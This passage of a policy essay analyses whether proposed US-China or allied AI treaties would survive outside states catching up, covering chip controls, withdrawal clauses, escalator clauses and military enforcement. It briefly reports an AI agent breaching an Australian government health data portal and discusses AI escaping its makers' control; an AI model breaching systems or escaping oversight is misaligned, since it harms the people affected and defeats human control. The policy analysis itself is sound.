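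An outside state that has the chips still needs somewhere to run them. Finke bases his proposed notice period on a four-month record, but he also gives twelve months as the fastest plan for a data centre using a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The shortest times in the table therefore assume that the outside state already has the buildings or can rent them. Renting chips makes this much easier, since a Chinese company can train a model in a Malaysian data centre that someone else built.

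### What would slow it down

Advanced chips are the main obstacle to catching up. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and the American and Dutch governments have kept those machines out of China since 2019. AI chips also need fast memory, and China cannot make enough of it. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, made in 2026 used Chinese memory. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

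China makes up part of the shortage with American chips, some bought legally, some rented abroad and some smuggled in. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had supplied the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Under an allied agreement, China's compute growth would therefore depend partly on how well the parties policed their exports.

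The same bottleneck works differently under a US-China agreement, because the outside states would include most of the countries that the chip industry relies on, such as the Netherlands for ASML's machines, South Korea for memory, Taiwan for factories and Japan for many materials. Although their AI companies are small, these countries could supply one another. However, the United States would have a great deal of influence over them, since most are American allies and depend on American chip designs.

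Qian doubts that China's other supposed advantages would let it overtake the United States during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but more power doesn't help without chips to use it. It trains many AI researchers, yet 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so Chinese companies train mostly on the same text as American ones. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says that in an allied slowdown, American companies can slow down by about as much as their lead over China before Chinese projects pull ahead.

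Chip shortages also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to try out new methods. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In the table, a state whose algorithms improve threefold a year needs 4.2 years to catch up if its compute stops growing, twice as long as if its compute also triples each year. It would not catch up if the lack of chips also stopped its algorithms from improving.

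Once the parties stop, an outside state has less and less to copy. It can still distil their existing models for as long as they sell access to them, and it can reuse methods they have published. Both help it catch up, but to overtake the parties it would have to make its own discoveries with far fewer chips, so pulling clearly ahead could take longer than catching up. Nobody has tested this, because the American companies have never stopped.

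### How missile programmes compare

Missile programmes moved much more slowly. China first fielded a missile able to reach the whole United States in about 1981, more than twenty years after the first American and Soviet ICBMs entered service. North Korea flew its first ICBM nineteen years after the Rumsfeld Commission's warning. Even in China's recent nuclear build-up, its stockpile grew by about 32 per cent a year, roughly tripling between 2020 and 2024. At that rate a hundredfold increase would take 17 years, compared with 2.1 years for the example of an outside state that triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency every year.

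The speed of a missile programme also depended little on what the treaty parties were doing at the time. North Korea relied on old Soviet designs, foreign help and its own engineers. No advance that the United States made after 1998 helped it much, and American restraint under the ABM Treaty didn't slow it down. AI developers that are behind, by contrast, learn from the leaders' models, papers and published weights, so an agreement that stopped the leaders would slow the outside states as well. The size of this effect is unknown, but it is an advantage that the missile treaties didn't have.

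The harm from an outside state would also build up differently. In the exit test set out earlier, each additional outside missile did a little more damage to the parties' interests. If an AI agreement is meant to keep anyone from building a system above some dangerous level, an outside state does little damage to that purpose while it is well below the level, but the agreement could fail almost at once when the state reaches it. The parties would need warning of this, and they might get little. After North Korea's satellite launch of 2012, the United States had several years' warning of an ICBM. Satellites can photograph a new data centre in an outside state, but they cannot detect an improvement in its algorithms.

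## How proposed AI agreements treat outside states, and whether they would hold

The United States and China hold talks on AI but have not agreed to limit it. Treaties that would do so exist only as researchers' proposals. Of the two most relevant, one would deny outside states the chips they need to catch up, by force if necessary, while the other would let its parties leave quickly if an outside state caught up.

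### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to start a formal dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI because the United States was ahead.

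The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at a Washington consultancy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. The channel connects only two countries, so it excludes Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

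When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Even on Bessent's account, the understanding covers how armies use AI and leaves each country free to train models as powerful as it likes. The dispute over chips also continued, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

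Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to freeze the gap, which is also why China has refused nuclear limits.

### Denying outside states the means

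Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, wrote the full text of a treaty in fifteen articles. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. One such system anywhere would defeat that purpose, so the draft covers outside states in much more detail than the ABM, INF or New START treaties did.

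The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. Other states could join, and the Council could add members, but it could amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. To train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the draft's absolute limit, a French company would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

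Access to chips is the main reward for joining. The parties would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to outside states. Selling chipmaking machines, even to another party, would need the Council's consensus, since a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Outside states would also need permission to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Refusing to join could therefore hurt a country's whole economy. An outside state could still rent computing power in a party's data centre, under supervision, though Scher and colleagues note that the parties could ban that too.

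The treaty would encourage the parties to spy on AI projects in outside states and require them to offer asylum to people who report secret projects. If an outside state seemed to be building superintelligence, the parties would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, Article XII would permit cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

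A party could withdraw on the usual supreme-interests grounds with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). It would then be subject to Article XII like any other outside state. Bush used the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause to leave and build what the treaty had banned. An American president could not do the same with this clause, because the country would first have to surrender the means of building what the agreement bans.

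It is hard to see who would make the United States or China do that. Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices, such as a switch in each country's data centres that would let the other shut them down, or chips that stop working unless several states renew their licences, but they left these out of the draft. Without them, only the other superpower could enforce the surrender, and only by threatening force against a nuclear-armed state.

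### A quick way out

Finke assumes a weaker treaty, in which the NATO countries and China cap training compute, some outside states have a smaller but real ability to build frontier AI, and nobody can shut down anyone else's chips. The main penalty for breaking the agreement would then be a damaged reputation. He expects the parties to press other states to sign, but if that fails, he wants a party to be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

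His notice period is four months, the time it takes to build a data centre. That is shorter than in most international agreements, at the 28th percentile of 86 in a survey he cites. He assumes that the parties cannot reliably predict or prevent growth in outside computing power. If they had good warning of such growth, they could accept a longer period.

Even a four-month notice period may be too long if the outside state rents a finished data centre. Suppose its training run takes 100 days and a party to the treaty gives notice on the day the run begins. The party is free to train its own model about three weeks after the outside model is complete, and then needs another 100 days to do so. Giving notice when the outside state starts buying chips would shorten the delay, but the party might then leave the treaty over a model that is never trained.

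If no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty let any party leave from the end of 1936 with two years' notice and without giving a reason, and Japan gave notice in time to leave on the first possible date.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
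| Expected parties | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | NATO countries and China |
| Limit | 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, and a ban on some research | A cap on training compute |
| Treatment of outside states | No AI chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | Pressure to sign |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, then new conditions, a two-year extension or an end |
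| Notice period | Twelve months | Four months |
| Chips after withdrawal | Surrendered or destroyed | Kept |

Finke's five-year term gives governments another way to leave the agreement. In most of the earlier examples, an outside state that started with a hundredth of the permitted compute would catch up within five years. A government that wanted to end the agreement could then cite that state as a reason to let it lapse, as the United States did with New START.

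### Letting outside states join

No equal nuclear ceiling would have suited both the United States and China. A cap on training compute avoids part of this problem because it can be the same for everyone. France and the United States could both train models up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither would have to accept a permanently lower limit.

The equality would be incomplete. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, and the owners would keep those models. The parties would also keep most of the world's chips. An outside state that joined would be locking in its disadvantage, and only Washington and Beijing would have a veto.

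The offer of chips would appeal most to states that want AI for ordinary uses, and would do little for a state that wants to build the world's most powerful model. The threat to withhold chips also works badly against Russia, Iran and North Korea, because American rules already restrict chip sales to them. To make membership attractive to these states, Washington would have to let them buy AI chips under inspection, which Congress would find hard to accept.

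The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain, offering civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. It has about 190 parties and is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Four exceptions in half a century would be an excellent record for most treaties. An AI agreement could not allow even one if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single superintelligence is as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

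A joint international project to build advanced AI might attract more states, because members would share in the result. Finke considers such a project as a possible condition for relaxing the limits. He warns that it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that if the treaty required certain states to join, any one of them could keep the limits in force by staying out.

### Raising the limit

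An AI agreement could copy the escalator clause of the 1930s. If an outside state trained a model with five times the permitted compute, each party could notify the others and then train a model with as much compute. The parties would still inspect one another, and no party could use the outside model as an excuse for unlimited training.

An escalator clause, which would raise the treaty's limits as outside states advance, would suit an agreement meant mainly to stop the parties from racing each other, but it would work badly for a ban on dangerous AI. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so the parties could train one while following the treaty's procedure. They could set a final ceiling that outside progress could not raise, but once an outside state passed it, they would again have to choose between staying in the treaty and leaving.

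The parties would also need to know what the outside state had done, which was the difficulty with Japan's battleships in 1938. Outsiders' estimates of how much compute a company used for a model are often rough, and a company in a state outside the agreement would have no duty to open its records.

As algorithms improve, the parties would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters to keep the same control over capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to 16/27 of a chip after three years. They therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training.

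Outside researchers would be free to continue their work, and any methods they published would work just as well on hidden chips inside the parties' territory. An outside state could therefore make the treaty harder to verify without building a powerful model. The draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body tighten the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. But the parties would then be restricting themselves further just as an outside state was advancing, which is politically much harder than responding by building bigger battleships.

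### Cutting off the chips

The United States already tries to control computing power in countries that have no agreement with it on AI development. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole through which Chinese companies had rented American chips in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China, or in one of some twenty other restricted states, more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

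The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and can apply to chips already installed in foreign data centres (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. American companies operating in the five countries are exempt but must report every month, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions. Days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which inspectors under an AI treaty would also need to know.

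The threshold suits a contest over frontier models but is too high to enforce a low treaty cap. At a third of their top speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need more than sixty years to match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and nearly eight months to match that of Qwen3. They would need less than seven weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Enforcing that ban would require a threshold nearly fifty times lower and far more inspectors.

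It is also uncertain how long the rule will last. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress to change that by law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as appearing to expand the department's authority and points to signs of a split within the government. The rule also cancelled the Biden administration's chip regulations, including a control on exporting model weights, and a later administration could cancel this rule just as easily.

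Chinese commentators argue that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). They have an interest in saying so, and shortages of memory and advanced machines still hold China back. But the argument has some force over a long agreement, because a state that expects to be denied chips permanently has a strong reason to pay for a chip industry that would otherwise make no economic sense. In July 2026 China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. If an allied agreement excluded China, those countries might one day be able to buy their chips from China instead.

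Under a US-China agreement, Washington would have to aim its controls at different countries. Most of its restrictions apply to China and other US adversaries, but the states outside the agreement would include Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. Some of these countries make products essential to the chip industry. A coalition that cut off South Korea would still need South Korean memory for its own chips. The supplier states would have to join at the start, probably with a share of the power that the draft reserves for Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues expect the Council might admit states with this kind of leverage.

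### Sabotage and air strikes

As precedents for Article XII, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer virus reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments will use force against a technology they fear, but the consequences are less reassuring. Fifteen months after the bombing, Iran was asserting control over the Strait of Hormuz, a crucial route for oil, The Korea Times reported, and Trump and Xi were still declaring that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon.

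Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Seven of the states that could be outside a US-China agreement have them: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Under an allied agreement, China would be the most likely target, and it has more than 600 warheads. Bombing a data centre there could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

The parties would promise not to treat one another's strikes as provocations, but this would not bind the state under attack, because a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. The draft also invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to self-defence after an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that a threat as fast and large as superintelligence may justify acting earlier, but other states may disagree, especially if they see the two strongest AI powers bombing a weaker competitor.

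The draft also makes it easy to misjudge a target. Under Article II, the parties would assume that anyone training above the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. That assumption would cover an outside state training a model the size of Qwen3, which already exists and has not caused a catastrophe. The draft does require strikes to be necessary, proportionate and open to review, but the review would come after the strike.

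The threat of force might still lead a small state to abandon an AI project, if it believed that both superpowers would act against it. Missile programmes have never faced a joint threat of this kind, because the United States and Russia or China usually disagreed about the state in question. The threat would be far less believable against a nuclear power.

### Defending against an outside state's AI

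Whether a party would gain by leaving depends partly on how well it could protect itself within the limit. The United States and China together hold between 82 and 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, by the estimates given earlier. They would keep the models they trained before the agreement and could run many copies to find and repair software flaws, detect attacks or design vaccines. An outside state's AI would be unlikely to give it a decisive advantage until it surpassed those models.

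Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. An engineered disease could be much easier to release than to stop. AI may become able to attack power grids and hospitals before anyone has finished securing them, and a superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody has thought of. Their argument is strongest when an AI built outside the agreement is far more capable than the parties' own, which is also when a government would most want to leave.

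The parties could relax the rules only for defensive uses. The draft lets the treaty's technical body authorise particular uses above the cap, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, and the parties might add an exception for a model trained only to repair software. But a model good at finding flaws in software is also good at exploiting them, so the other party might doubt that the exception was only defensive, as Russia did with the Alaskan missile defence it rejected in 2000.

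The exit test needs one addition here. It assumed that whatever a party built after leaving would answer the outside threat, which may be untrue of AI. Let H be the harm that an outside state's AI would do if unanswered, s the share that permitted defences prevent, and e the share of the remaining harm that a party could prevent by building a more powerful AI of its own. Leaving pays when

e·H·(1−s) > R,

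where R is again the value of the partner's restraint. The table uses invented numbers, with H = 100 and R = 20.

| Purpose of the AI a party would build | Outside AI weaker than the parties' old models (s = 0.9) | Outside AI stronger than them (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| To match a rival government that controls its AI (e = 0.8) | 8: stay | 40: leave |
| To stop an AI that has escaped its makers' control (e = 0.1) | 1: stay | 5: stay |

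An outside state's progress justifies leaving the agreement only in the upper right cell. If the danger is a hostile government with a better weapon, a party can hope to match that weapon. If the danger is that nobody can control advanced AI, building another system does little good and creates a second source of the same danger. Two governments could therefore see the same outside project and reach opposite decisions because they disagreed about whether advanced AI can be controlled.

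### Why an agreement might erode

The simplest reason to expect failure is that an agreement might last only months without China and perhaps a couple of years with it. American exits from arms treaties followed changes of officials more closely than changes in foreign arsenals. Finke's five-year agreement would span at least one American presidential election, and a new president who disliked it would probably have a foreign AI project to cite as a reason for leaving.

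The gains from leading would also be much larger than they were for missiles. An extra hundred INF-range missiles would not have let any country dominate the world. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence might give its makers unrivalled economic and military power if they could control it. If most states held back, an outside state that continued would face less competition for that power. A rich outside state could also hire the most frustrated researchers from the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

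American officials could argue, as Trump does now, that a country in the lead gains nothing by slowing down. That argument is strongest against an agreement among allies, which would not bind the main rival. A US-China agreement would bind both countries, so an American president who wanted to leave it would have to name another state as the threat, and no other state today has anything like China's resources.

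The argument that outside states would erode an AI agreement depends on the assumption that whoever built the most powerful AI could control it and keep the benefits. If the builder could not, there would be no such benefits to fear losing, and an outside state's lead would endanger its own government as well as everyone else.

### Why it might hold

No missile treaty could stop outside states from getting steel, fuel and engineers, but chips for advanced AI come from very few places. The supply depends on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, on TSMC, which makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and on two or three memory companies. Scher and colleagues think that most AI chips come from a single generation of TSMC's technology, made in two or three plants. If the states that host these companies took part, an outside state might need a decade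 or more to build its own supply. It would also have fewer new American and Chinese models to copy.

The United States and China would also share a reason to use this control. North Korea's missiles worried only one party to the ABM Treaty, but a superintelligence developed outside the agreement would threaten both countries. Each could put pressure on states the other cannot easily influence, the United States on its allies, and China on North Korea and some of its 28 partners. Their joint work against the spread of nuclear weapons, though uneven, is the nearest precedent.

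The United States would also lose more by leaving an AI agreement than it did in the arms cases. Russia was already cheating when the United States left the INF Treaty. If the United States left an AI agreement because of a project in, say, the Gulf, it would free China from its limits, and China would be a far more dangerous competitor than the Gulf project. In the test above, R would be large and H fairly small for as long as China complied. The United States and China would have good reason to stop the Gulf project together first.

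All of this assumes that dangerous AI will continue to need thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs that this may be changing, as newer models gain some of their ability from longer computation when they answer a question. They also warn that an entirely different method might need far less hardware. The parties could then not deny an outside state the means to build dangerous AI, or be sure that their own partner was complying.

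For an agreement to hold, the fear that led states to sign it would also have to last. The United States and China would probably sign only if both were convinced that advanced AI threatened them, so their present indifference to limits is weak evidence of how they would behave under a treaty. But if the treaty worked, years would pass without a disaster, while some outside state demonstrated a model that cured a disease or ran its factories. People in the member states would see the benefits they had given up, but would have to trust that the treaty had prevented a catastrophe.
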